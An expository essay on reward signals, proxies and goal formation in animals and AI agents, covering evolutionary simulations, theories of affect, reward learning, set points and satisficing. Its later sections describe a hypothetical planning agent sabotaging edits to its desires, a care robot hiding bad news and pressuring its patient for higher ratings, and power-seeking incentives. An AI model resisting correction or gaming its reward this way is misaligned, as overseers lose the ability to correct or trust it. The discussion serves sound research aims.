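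When an Ent becomes a mother, she compares the amount of each kind of reward she has collected with the amount expected by her age. If she has collected more than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher weight for that kind of reward. If she has collected less, the inherited weight is slightly lower. The expectations change in the same direction. Ents that collect many coins therefore have offspring that value coins more, but they also tend to have fewer offspring, so this preference doesn't spread.

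Bailey first kept both rewards and behaviour fixed. The population could survive a steady supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds, but it always died out at 50 or more. He then increased the supply gradually. Ents that continued to learn with fixed rewards lasted about 50 per cent longer than Ents that didn't learn, but they died out too. They received a reward of 1 for an offspring and 0.3 for a coin, and lost 1 for dying early. They would have received more reward by collecting fewer coins, but they didn't discover this in time. So adding a reward for reproduction was not enough to protect them from a bad proxy.

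When mothers could pass on adjusted weights, the population survived a supply of more than 250 coins every 10 seconds, and the weight on coins fell from 0.3 towards zero. Bailey then replaced the coins with "vitamins" that increased energy and fertility. The weight on vitamins rose to the maximum of 1 in about 8,000 simulated seconds for weak vitamins and 4,000 for strong ones, while the weight on eating fell. For poisons, the weight dropped almost to zero. When the weight started near zero, it stayed there for coins but rose to 1 for vitamins.

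When the Ents' bodies could evolve as well, the population died out if the coin supply rose quickly. If the supply rose more slowly, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived, and a much larger population eventually collected nearly all the coins.

These simulations show that a population can revise its rewards without anyone specifying a goal for it. They model genetic evolution only loosely, because mothers pass on changes based on their own experience, which is more like upbringing. The list of things that can earn a reward is also fixed in advance, so ents can give those things new weights but can't start to value anything else.

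### Can genes refer to what a brain hasn't learned yet?

A more basic obstacle to an inherited goal of reproducing may be that brains acquire most of their concepts through experience. If an animal ever forms the concept of a descendant, the neurons that represent it may differ between individuals, and they won't have that role when the brain first develops. Genes can't easily connect a reward to a concept if they can't specify which neurons will represent it. They can connect a reward to a taste receptor or a sensor in the stomach wall, because these develop in much the same way in every member of the species.

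One reply is that genes don't have to locate such concepts, because bodies pursued goals before complex brains evolved. Organisms without neurons find food, avoid danger, and regulate their internal chemistry. When brains evolved, selection could connect them to these older control systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Hunger, for example, results from a good deal of computation in the body. Genes can make hunger unpleasant, and the brain can then learn what relieves it.

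Learned concepts can then gain value through the body. When a person recognises a lion, the body releases stress hormones, and the brain senses the resulting changes. The salt-deprived rats described earlier are also consistent with this, since their bodies' need for sodium changed the value of a cue they had learned.

The reply helps explain how animals can have sophisticated goals, but it explains some goals better than others. The body measures its own energy and temperature, but it has no obvious internal variable for a relative's welfare. Genes might use cues instead, such as the smell of whoever shares the nest. We also don't know what simpler representations our ancestors' brains contained, or whether selection attached rewards to those first.

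Genes can specify a bodily state or a sensory cue more easily than the abstract idea of leaving descendants. This doesn't explain why animals aren't rewarded only for giving birth, which the body can detect. To explain that, we still need Robson's point that births are too rare to learn from, or Singh and colleagues' finding that agents rewarded only for the final goal may fail to achieve it.

### When the environment changes

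Proxies like these can fail when the environment changes, which biologists call evolutionary mismatch. In the foraging example, an enjoyment of 3 units per hour raised the animal's yield from 8 to 12.5. Suppose the fruit then loses its special value, so s falls from 3 to 0 while t stays at 2. The animal still forages for 5 hours, although 2 would now be best. Its yield is 2 × 5 − 12.5 = −2.5, compared with 2 for an animal that wants only offspring. The enjoyment now lowers its yield by 4.5 units, the same amount it used to add.

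The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* describe the human taste for sweet and fatty foods as a typical mismatch story. The taste was useful when such foods were scarce, but it leads many people to overeat now that they are cheap. Learning doesn't solve the problem, because a person can discover that sugar is harmful and still enjoy it. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that mismatch doesn't cause every inner conflict. In their model, a tempting food can make a person uncomfortable even in the environment where the taste evolved, and the arrangement is still useful overall.

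Contraception shows even more clearly that the signal differs from what selection favours. It prevents sex from leading to offspring but leaves the desire for sex intact. Someone whose only goal was to reproduce would have little use for it, except perhaps to time births. Fertility also fell as incomes rose, which Rayo and Robson cite as evidence that people will trade expected offspring for other things. Birth numbers alone aren't conclusive, since parents may have fewer children so they can invest more in each.

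The main lesson for artificial agents is that a limited learner may do better on its designer's metric if it is rewarded for something else. This doesn't depend on an analogy with animals, since Singh and colleagues' agents were artificial, though their environments were very small. The constraints on genes apply less to artificial agents. A designer can give an agent facts directly, or wait until it has learned a concept and then train it to pursue that concept. She can also change a reward as soon as she sees it failing, whereas natural selection takes generations.

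That ability helps only if the designer notices the failure. Even then, a new signal doesn't immediately erase what the agent learned from the old one. The designer also needs a way to judge whether the new reward is better. Singh and colleagues could compare 54,000 reward functions because they had a formula for fitness, the number of meals eaten. Natural selection works without a formula because unsuccessful animals leave fewer descendants. Bailey's simulation relies on the same process and lets whole populations die out, which would be an unacceptable way to find mistakes in the reward of a robot that works among people.

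## Does an agent driven by satisfaction form goals of its own?

The trained battery robot has a target that nobody gave it, the dock in the corner. People also acquire goals far beyond food and warmth, such as winning a race or becoming a lawyer. Psychologists disagree about whether such goals drive behaviour or only describe it. AI researchers have a related dispute about whether an agent that learns from reward comes to want reward or something else.

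### Acting on expected feelings

Suppose a scientist spends a week writing a grant application. Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, proposes that the only value that moves her to act is how she expects to feel. The usual account is that she wants the grant, chooses actions that will help her get it, and feels good or bad depending on how things go. Shenhav uses "feeling", or *affect*, for anything that varies continuously along dimensions such as good to bad and calm to excited. This includes brief and nearly neutral feelings, and a person can have several at once. The hypothesis does not cover habits, which run without any valuation.

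While she writes, the scientist can think of many states, such as submitting the application, missing the deadline, winning the grant, reading an email that has just arrived, or eating lunch. Thinking of a state brings some of the feeling she associates with it, and the feeling is stronger when the state seems near or likely. Each thing she could do next makes some of these states more likely and others less likely. She does whatever most improves the feelings she expects.

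With made-up numbers, suppose missing the deadline would feel like −10 and an hour of writing lowers the chance of missing it by 20 percentage points. The hour is then worth 2. At eleven o'clock lunch is worth 1, so she writes. By one o'clock she is hungrier and lunch is worth 3, so she eats. For Shenhav, only her expected feelings changed, and when we say her goal changed from the grant to food, we are describing what those feelings led her to do.

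In *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, Hadi (2026) summarises a talk in which Shenhav gave two reasons for this view. First, theories that start from goals can't explain how a person selects one, and laboratory studies hide this gap because the experimenter sets the goal. Second, if people had a "cold" source of value alongside their feelings, they would need a further standard for weighing one against the other.

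In Shenhav's account, someone who only follows feelings can still finish a long project. He compares the process to the way a self-driving car plans, by predicting a short stretch ahead, picking the best action, and then predicting again. He suggests that the feeling attached to leaving a course helps keep a person on it. For example, someone in the middle of a talk rarely thinks of walking out. If a buzzing phone prompts the thought, she at once imagines how terrible leaving would be, and stays.

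At the same talk, Rosa Cao asked whether this is just reinforcement learning with affect as the reward. Shenhav granted that the two are close if one accepts a single value function, but said his agent doesn't need a stored value for every possible action, only a feeling about the few outcomes it has in mind. Cao objected that the agent would then have to know all the possible outcomes. Shenhav answered that it only has to work with the outcomes it gets from perception.

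How radical the hypothesis is depends on what we mean by a goal. The scientist's thought of winning the grant describes an outcome she wants, and together with the good feeling it brings, it comes very close to being an explicit goal. Shenhav rejects a separate step in which she first picks a goal and then uses it to direct her actions, but his theory still needs descriptions of outcomes.

### Goals first, feelings second

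In the goal-directed theory of the psychologist Agnes Moors, the agent instead starts with a goal, and its feelings arise as it compares the goal with its situation and responds to any gap. It can adopt an easier goal, reinterpret the situation, or act. A student who wants a 10 in her final exam and is on track for a 5 might settle for a 7, decide that grades mean little, or study harder. If she decides to act, she picks the action with the highest expected utility.

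Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, turned the theory into equations. For a single goal, and an agent that is sure what state it is in, they come down to this:

D = t − f

A_D = v if D = 0, and −v × D if D > 0

A_R = the highest value of p × v among the available actions

A = A_D + A_R

Here t is the target, f is the current score, and D is the gap between them. The importance of the goal is v, and p is the agent's estimate of the chance that an action will close the gap completely. The feeling from the gap is A_D, the feeling from having something promising to do is A_R, and the total is A.

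In one simulation, an agent walks along a corridor towards a goal at the far end. Each step has a 10 per cent chance of dropping it into a trap. With five steps to go, its chance of reaching the goal is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The table shows the calculations for an agent that knows about the trap, with a target of 5, an importance of 1 and a trap score of −3.

| Where the agent is | Gap | Feeling from the gap | Feeling from the best action | Total |
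|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps from the goal | 5 | −5 | 0.59 | −4.41 |
| One step from the goal | 1 | −1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| At the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| In the trap | 8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |

The agent feels better as it gets closer, partly because the gap shrinks and partly because success becomes more likely. When only arrival counts, the gap stays at 5 until the agent arrives, so any earlier improvement comes from rising hope. Falling into the trap then removes the hope without changing the gap. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that this separates disappointment, a fall in A_R, from loss, a fall in A_D. An agent that doesn't know about the trap is fully confident at every step, so when only arrival counts, its feelings stay flat until it arrives or falls in.

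A second simulation used a die and an agent that wants a six. Before the agent learns that it can throw the die, its total is −5. Once it learns this, the total rises to about −4.83, because it now has a one-in-six chance of getting a six. If near misses count, a five leaves it at −1 and a one at −5.

These patterns look familiar from human life, but Hilpert and colleagues haven't yet compared them with human data. The agents had only one available action in each state, so the simulations show what feelings the equations produce along the way but don't test whether the theory predicts choices. The modeller also supplies both the target and its importance. The theory lets one goal serve a higher one, as driving home for Christmas serves a wish to belong, but it doesn't explain where the higher goal comes from.

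Richard Ngo's "goal-models", from February 2026, are another goals-first view, in which a goal is a model of a wanted world.

### Set points that people learn

A video game gives its player points, but the brain has to work out for itself what the taste of an apple is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?*. To resolve it, they extend the homeostatic formula, in which reward is the reduction in distance from a set point, beyond bodily needs. They suggest that people learn set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and social status, and that progress towards any of these is rewarding, as water is to someone thirsty.

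This would make some hard choices manageable. A school pupil can't compare every future that each career might lead to. According to Juechems and Summerfield, she first settles on a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then prefers whatever brings her closer to it, so she studies for her exams when her friends go out. Unlike a hungry animal, she can describe her set point, but the same subtraction works for both, so an explicit goal can also generate a satisfaction signal.

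Taxi drivers whose shifts vary in length tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when an extra hour would pay unusually well. We would expect this if they had a set point for the day's earnings, so it is some evidence for the theory. Money is otherwise a difficult case, because people who become rich often go on wanting more.

Juechems and colleagues tested the idea of balancing learned needs with a virtual zoo. Participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. With 2 lions and 6 elephants, they earned 2 units, which one more lion would raise to 3 and three more elephants would leave unchanged. People gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the current imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance, and activity in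 the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked the imbalance itself. Because the experimenters paid people to keep the numbers balanced, the study shows that people can pursue such a set point when paid to, but not whether they would form one unprompted.

In another experiment, people gambled in separate rounds. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex tracked how much they had won so far in each round, although nobody showed them the total or gave them a reason to keep count. A brain that compares its present wealth with a set point would need such a running total, but the finding doesn't show that the brain makes this comparison.

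Juechems and Summerfield accept that people also do things simply because they are pleasant, such as buying shoes on impulse or taking another bite of dessert when full. They say a complete theory must still explain how people learn which states bring a goal closer.

### Telling the theories apart

Many observations fit all three theories. A taxi driver may stop working because he has reached a set point, because he has closed the gap to a goal, or because he expects to feel content at home and anxious if he falls short. To tell the theories apart, we need cases where they predict different choices.

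One such case follows from the equations of Hilpert and colleagues. Their agent ranks actions by p × v, which depends on the chance of success and ignores how bad a failure would be. An agent that follows expected feelings has to count the failures too. Suppose both agents face these two options, with the importance of the goal set at 1 and feelings after the action given by A_D:

| Option | Chance of success | Gap after a failure | p × v | Average feeling afterwards |
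|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| Bold | 0.6 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 8 = −2.6 |

The goal-directed agent picks the bold option, while the feeling-directed agent picks the cautious one. A supporter of the goal-directed theory could account for the cautious choice by giving the agent a second goal of staying out of trouble, so the test counts against only the simplest version of the theory.

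Hadi reports that a student in Shenhav's laboratory asked people to list their goals for the next day, what they expected to happen if they did or didn't complete each one, and how good or bad those outcomes would be. The bad outcomes people expected from leaving a goal undone were a better predictor of which goals they pursued than the good outcomes they expected from completing it. Choice evidently depends on more than the chance of success and the appeal of the goal. But the participants began by writing down goals, so the study can't show that goals are a by-product.

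Shenhav also predicts that a single representation of an outcome drives both reflexive reactions and deliberate choices. If so, we would expect the two to change together. But newly sodium-deprived rats approached a salt cue at once, while in several experiments they chose salt-earning actions only after tasting salt again. Shenhav could reply that the cue makes the rat think of saltiness and the action doesn't, since in his theory an outcome matters only when the animal thinks of it. That reply would need testing, because it could explain away almost any mismatch.

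Brain imaging has so far done little to settle the question. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that the neural circuits predicting people's behaviour also predict their positive and negative arousal, and calls this consistent with theories of anticipated feeling. But the goal-directed theory predicts the same overlap, because in that theory actions and feelings come from the same process.

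A better test would change how people expect to feel about success without changing how much they value it or how likely they think it is. For example, a runner might become convinced that she will feel nothing if she wins, but still think the race worth winning. Shenhav's hypothesis implies that she will train less unless another feeling, such as dread of losing, motivates her instead, while the goal-directed theory implies that she will train as before.

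### Does training on reward make an agent want reward?

A designer of an artificial agent can know what earns reward and still be wrong about what the agent pursues. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that "reward is not the optimization target". On his view, reward shapes an agent's dispositions, but the agent typically doesn't aim at it. When docking earns reward, training strengthens whatever in the battery robot led it to the dock. The robot would aim at reward itself only if training strengthened some plan or thought about reward, and it may have no concept of reward. Similarly, a teacher's praise may explain why someone took up the piano, even though as an adult they play for the music.

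One reply is that although reward isn't usually a target state, an agent that keeps learning still needs it as a success metric. The reason given is that the agent can't use the strength of its existing dispositions to judge how valuable the information from exploring would be.

Animal brains seem to have a common scale of value. In the orbitofrontal cortex, for example, single cells respond to the value of a drink on offer, whichever drink it is. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that a common scale is a full explanation and suggest that the brain tracks each need separately and acts on whichever is most pressing. The argument from exploration is also limited, because an agent can explore at random or seek novelty without calculating what exploration is worth, although it will explore less efficiently.

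Planning agents are a more serious problem for Turner's argument, which applies most easily to agents that learn a policy directly, without planning. If an agent always picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and its predictions are accurate, it will act as though it wanted reward, whether or not it has a concept of reward.

### A planner with editable desires

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examines the planning case in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His planner has a model of the world and scores parts of that model by how desirable they are. It compares plans by these scores and picks the best. It learns only from the rewards it actually receives, and can't look up the reward an imagined situation would bring.

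A second process adjusts the scores to match the rewards. If the planner gives a situation a desirability score of 10 and the situation then brings a reward of −5, the second process lowers the score. Byrnes compares this process to a little demon that edits the planner's desires. The process doesn't understand the world, so it follows crude rules, such as changing the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about when the mismatch occurred.

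The planner and the editing process together tend to maximise reward over time, but the planner by itself pursues the things it has come to desire, which may be sweets, friends or the dock in the corner. This distinction partly resolves the dispute over Turner's claim.

The planner's desires don't automatically shift from these things to reward itself. A child learns early that eating sweets predicts a reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. This doesn't make her want the signals, because the thought of sweets already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no surprise to change her desires. Byrnes expects that such an agent may acquire some desire for reward itself, but alongside many other desires, which affects whether it would tamper with its reward.

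Crude edits also leave the planner with conflicting desires. Someone may want both to get up early and to stay in bed. The same plan can attract or repel her depending on how she thinks about it.

In a variation that Byrnes believes is closer to how brains work, the editing process trains a set of predictions, such as "this plan will lead to a lot of food". A simple built-in function then combines these predictions with the body's current state. Hunger makes plans that are predicted to lead to food more desirable, and fullness makes them less so. The animal can therefore change what it wants in a moment, as the sodium-deprived rats did, without relearning anything.

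An agent that knows about the editing process can also have desires about it. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry changed, but he would mind very much if something made him gradually stop loving his children. An agent with plans for the future has a reason to resist any edit that would make it abandon them, so Byrnes expects that by default it will sabotage the process if it can. Its goals are then its own in a strong sense, because it will defend them against the signal that produced them. The agent might instead come to approve of the editing, and Byrnes hopes designers can bring this about.

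### Too much editing or too little

Byrnes argues that this creates a dilemma. If the editing continues indefinitely, the agent's desires come to match the reward too closely, including the reward's mistakes. If the editing stops, the agent keeps whatever desires it has by then, which may already be wrong or go wrong later.

Suppose a care robot receives a reward whenever its patient rates her day as comfortable. While training continues, the robot's desires move closer to what the reward measures, which is the rating. If the robot finds that she gives higher ratings when it hides bad news or stands over her until she presses the right button, it comes to desire those actions too. More training makes this worse, because those actions do earn reward.

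The designer might therefore stop the editing once the robot seems to care about the patient's comfort. Its desires at that point will depend partly on the order of its experiences, so two robots with the same reward could end up with different ones. A bigger problem is that the robot's concepts will keep changing as it learns about the world. Suppose it has come to associate comfort with a warm room, a calm voice and an absence of pain. The patient then begins physiotherapy, which hurts now but will help her walk again. A human carer can think about this and notice how she feels. The robot has no feelings to consult and no longer learns from rewards, so what it does will depend on how it happens to extend its concept of comfort to physiotherapy.

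Stopping training early may not keep the robot honest, because it could learn the wrong desire first. Machine-learning engineers often stop early to prevent overfitting, in which a model first learns the real pattern in its data and then starts to fit the noise. But the robot's ratings drop when the patient catches it in a lie, so "don't get caught lying" predicts them more directly than "don't lie", and the robot may never go through a stage of valuing honesty.

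A designer could also try to block only some edits. Human sympathy may depend on something like this. On one hypothesis, the brain's system for recognising other people learns only while someone is present, but it also responds when we think of someone absent. We would then feel bad about cheating an absent friend and wouldn't learn to stop feeling bad, even if we never got caught. This hypothesis doesn't tell a designer which edits to block in a robot.

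Researchers disagree about how poorly an agent's concepts would apply to unfamiliar cases. Optimists point out that language models have absorbed moral ideas from human culture and already apply them quite sensibly to such cases. Pessimists reply that this ability comes mostly from imitating human writing and may weaken as reinforcement learning shapes more of a system's behavior. The disagreement is therefore partly about how designers will train future systems.

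### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the reward contains no mistake, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose the battery robot trains in a room where the dock always stands under the only lamp. "Drive to the dock" and "drive to the lamp" then lead to the same movements and earn the same reward on every trial, so if the lamp is easier to see, the robot may well learn to drive to the lamp.

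The designer then freezes the robot's policy and puts it in a room where the lamp and the dock are at opposite ends. The robot steers around the furniture, stops under the lamp, and runs out of power. It still navigates well, but to the wrong place. The reward function is still correct, because it would give the robot nothing for standing under the lamp.

The care robot's reward measured the wrong thing, whereas the remedy here is more varied experience. If the designer had moved the lamp around during training, driving to the lamp would soon have stopped working. If she had left learning switched on, the robot could still correct itself, as long as its battery lasted. But a designer can separate the dock from the lamp only if she has thought of the lamp, and a real environment contains many features that happen to coincide with success.

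### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that had been told its goal explicitly. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The model could see the whole grid. It made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. When they rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, the model's performance did not change significantly, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

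In a further test, some grids had a locked door blocking the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. Other grids had a key but no door, so the key had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75 per cent were towards the key.

The second figure is smaller than it sounds, because about 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, and moves off the best route and towards the key made up only about 2 per cent of the total. Arghal and colleagues also don't report how often a random wrong move would have gone towards the key, which could be fairly often in a small grid.

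A third kind of grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, more than the half we might expect from an indifferent agent. The results don't include how often it took the same route without the key, so something other than the key may explain some of this preference. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present and in 75.5 per cent on otherwise identical grids without it, although a slightly larger share of its moves was optimal when the key was there.

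Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model's training conflicted with its instructions. Text about games often connects keys with progress, and the model may not fully suppress this association when it receives a different goal. They didn't test this explanation. Alternatively, the prompt may have made the key seem important by explaining what keys and doors do. Repeating the experiment with an equally conspicuous object unrelated to games, or with a key that the prompt doesn't mention, would help distinguish between these explanations.

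The study is only indirect evidence about agents that learn from a satisfaction signal, because the model received no reward during the runs and nobody has traced its bias toward keys to a reward during training. The results suggest that an explicit goal doesn't necessarily replace the tendencies an agent has already learned, but they come from one small model, and a more capable one might ignore the key.

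Arghal and colleagues also trained separate classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid, so many of its apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were.

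Finding the goal's location in the model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues found that altering the activity in single layers didn't change the model's actions, and that they had to alter all the layers at once to have an effect. They also used the probes only on the ordinary navigation task, so it remains unknown whether the model represented the useless key as a place to reach or moved towards it without such a representation.

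## Does a signal that can be filled up keep an agent moderate?

A hungry animal eats until it is full and then does something else. People who worry about artificial agents often imagine one that always gains from having more of something. Money, computing power and control over its surroundings would help such an agent whatever it was collecting, so it would have a lasting reason to seek power. An agent that can meet its needs seems safer, because it has no reason to pursue any one thing without limit. According to *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a bounded objective should weaken the incentive to seek power, provided the agent can achieve the objective fairly easily, and especially if a broad range of outcomes counts as success.

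### Three ways to score the same fuel

Suppose a robot needs 10 units of fuel. Its designer could score the amount it holds, x, in these ways:

| Fuel held | Unbounded: x | Saturating: x up to 10, then always 10 | Set point: −(x − 10)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | −100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | −8,100 |

The unbounded score always rises with more fuel. The saturating score stops rising at 10 units, so the robot has no reason either to stop there or to continue, and it might do either. Only the set-point score falls when the robot has more than 10 units, so a robot with 20 should burn or give away 10 of them.

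A score that levels off gradually restrains the robot even less. If the score for collecting x units is 10x/(x + 5), 100 units give 9.52 and 1,000 units give 9.95, so a robot that takes every gain, however small, will never stop collecting.

A set point also limits only the quantity it applies to. If x is the fuel in the robot's tank, the robot loses nothing by keeping another thousand units in a shed. Similarly, fullness stops a squirrel from overeating but not from burying nuts.

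### Good enough

Settling for enough is usually called satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in papers from 1955 and 1956. A satisficer has an aspiration level and looks for an option that reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the examples of a person who stops looking at apartments once one is good enough, and an animal that needs enough energy to survive the night but doesn't need the most it could get.

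Satisficing is a rule for choosing, so it can restrain an agent even when more would be better. But the rule sets only a minimum, so a robot that needs 10 units of fuel may take a plan that yields a million if it finds that plan first.

An agent with an aspiration level can become reckless when it falls short of that level. Suppose a bird can feed at a site that always provides 8 units of food or at one that provides 0 or 12 with equal chances. If it needs 7 units to survive the night, the first site is safe. If it needs 10, it will die at the first site but has an even chance of surviving at the second. Shinriki and colleagues cite field and laboratory work in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake was below what they required and reliable ones when it was above. A graded drive can instead make a hungry animal averse to risk if the drive is convex.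 So a designer who wants caution under scarcity has a reason to prefer such a drive to an aspiration level.

### Can learners keep to a set point?

Roland Pihlakas proposes giving agents several needs, each with a set point, so that a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. For open-ended aims such as profit, he recommends diminishing returns, where each further unit counts for less. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) turns these ideas into a set of benchmarks, with early contributions from Joel Pyykkö.

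The agents move around a walled grid with 5 × 5 usable squares. In the simplest task, eating always earns points. In the homeostasis tasks, eating still earns points, but the agent loses points when its food level is too low or too high. Other tasks add a need for water or add gold that the agent can collect without limit.

Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three neural network designs. He trained each learner for about a million steps and repeated the training 100 times. He compared the learners with random movement and rules he wrote by hand. He also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which learned only from the record of its own earlier steps. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

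| Task | Random movement | Nine learners, worst to best | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a set point | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water with set points | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and water, plus gold | −177.25 | −183.50 to −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

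Some of the learners couldn't even find unlimited food reliably, so their failure at the harder tasks is weak evidence about set points. But the three versions of the DQN algorithm scored above 19.8 with unlimited food and no better than about −90.7 once the food had a set point. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best learner improved to −72.91, still far below the hand-written rules, which show that the tasks are feasible.

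The agents may have got these scores by starving rather than by being greedy. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75, as did two of the learners in the fixed layout, and its score with two needs, −185.50, is exactly double that. Scores would match like this if the agents never ate or drank, whereas an overeater's score would depend on how soon it reached the food. GPT-4o mini scored 16.45 points more when gold was available, as if it had collected gold and ignored both needs. This is a guess from the scores, because Pihlakas doesn't report what the agents did and could run only one trial per task for the language model.

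### Language models with two needs

A later test removed the grid, so an agent couldn't fail by getting lost. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a text description of a need with a target level. At each step the model chose an amount to consume. The level then rose by that amount and also changed at random by between −5 and +3, so consuming about one unit per step would hold it steady. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. The model had access to all its earlier actions and rewards, and each run lasted 100 steps.

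In ten runs each, both models mostly kept a single need near its target. With two independent needs, they often let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then kept consuming for the second need, which ended 227 units above a target of 100. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at a time until it reached 325 units in a step. By then the level was almost 11,000 units above the target, and the model earned 325 points for what it consumed but lost over 100,000 for the excess.

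The models also struggled with a task that had diminishing returns. At each step, a model divided up to 10 units between two totals and earned points based on the logarithm of each total. It was also penalized for letting the totals drift apart. Even with a hint to balance them, GPT-4o mini ended one run with totals of 125 and 1,105, where adding a unit to the smaller total would have earned about nine times as much as adding it to the larger. In one of Claude's runs with the hint, the totals were much closer, at 659 and 571.

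These examples don't show how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs to illustrate types of failure and reported no overall rates. Some runs went well from start to finish. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, or that training on simple sums of rewards may have taught them to concentrate on one thing, but they tested neither explanation.

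The models read about these rewards but weren't trained on them, so their set points were closer to explicit goals than to a satisfaction signal. The failures show that a bounded objective doesn't make an agent moderate if the agent fails to pursue it. They don't show that set points lead to excess, because excess scored very badly in this system.

### Aiming at an average

The second design makes moderation part of the decision rule. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents whose goal is to make the *expected* total of some quantity equal a target, called the aspiration. An expected total above the target counts as a miss, just like one below it. These agents therefore have an explicit goal rather than a satisfaction signal.

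The simplest version assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its world and that the task ends after a limited number of steps. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected total that it could still get from each state and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each action, take the value within that action's range that is closest to the current aspiration E. This is the action's own aspiration.
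2. Pick one action whose aspiration, E₋, is at most E and another whose aspiration, E₊, is at least E.
3. Take the second action with probability p = (E − E₋)/(E₊ − E₋), and otherwise take the first. If both aspirations equal E, either action will do.
4. See which state results. If the chosen action's aspiration was, say, a quarter of the way up that action's range, set the new aspiration a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

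Step 3 makes the average of the two aspirations equal E, and step 4 preserves that average whatever happens next. SatisfIA proves that the expected total then equals the original target, as long as the model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest totals the agent could expect at the start.

In one of the project's examples, an agent goes to a market to buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking always gets it there in time, but public transport does so only two times out of three, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. The expected number of apples therefore ranges from 3 to 6 for walking and from 2 to 4 for public transport. Suppose the agent's aspiration is 3. Both ranges include 3, so it may travel either way. If it walks, it buys one pack and always returns with 3 apples. If it takes public transport, 3 is halfway up the range, so at the market it aims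 for 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, and tosses a coin between one pack and two. It then comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each a third of the time, which averages 3, the same as walking.

The guarantee thus does not limit how far a single outcome may lie from the target. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet this target in expectation by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

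The algorithm avoids this only if the agent picks suitable actions in step 2. Usually only one policy, or very few, will maximise a quantity, but a great many will achieve an average in the middle of the range, so the designer can favour safer ones. Finding a good criterion for this is difficult. In an example from SatisfIA, an agent needs 14 apples within a week and can harvest at most 6 a day. With a criterion that keeps its aspiration away from the ends of the range, the agent harvests the maximum on the first two days. With one that penalises large daily harvests, it does nothing for four days, harvests 2 apples on the fifth, and then has to harvest 6 on each of the last two. With both criteria combined, it still harvests 6 on the first day. All of these criteria cover only one step ahead, so the project went on to study measures that take later actions into account.

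Real tasks also involve more than one quantity. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* gives the example of deciding how many apples to buy and the most money to spend, and sketches an extension in which the aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) develop the formal treatment of several criteria in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*.

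### Share of trials times surplus

The aspiration-based agent needs a model of its world. The risk-sensitive satisficing rule, which Shinriki and colleagues analyse, is for an agent that has to learn what its options are worth by trying them. The agent always picks the option with the highest value, where

value = (n/N) × (r̄ − S)

Here n is how often the agent has tried the option, N is the agent's total number of trials, r̄ is the option's average reward so far, and S is the aspiration level. An option's value is its share of the trials times its average reward minus the aspiration level, or (n/N)(r̄ − S).

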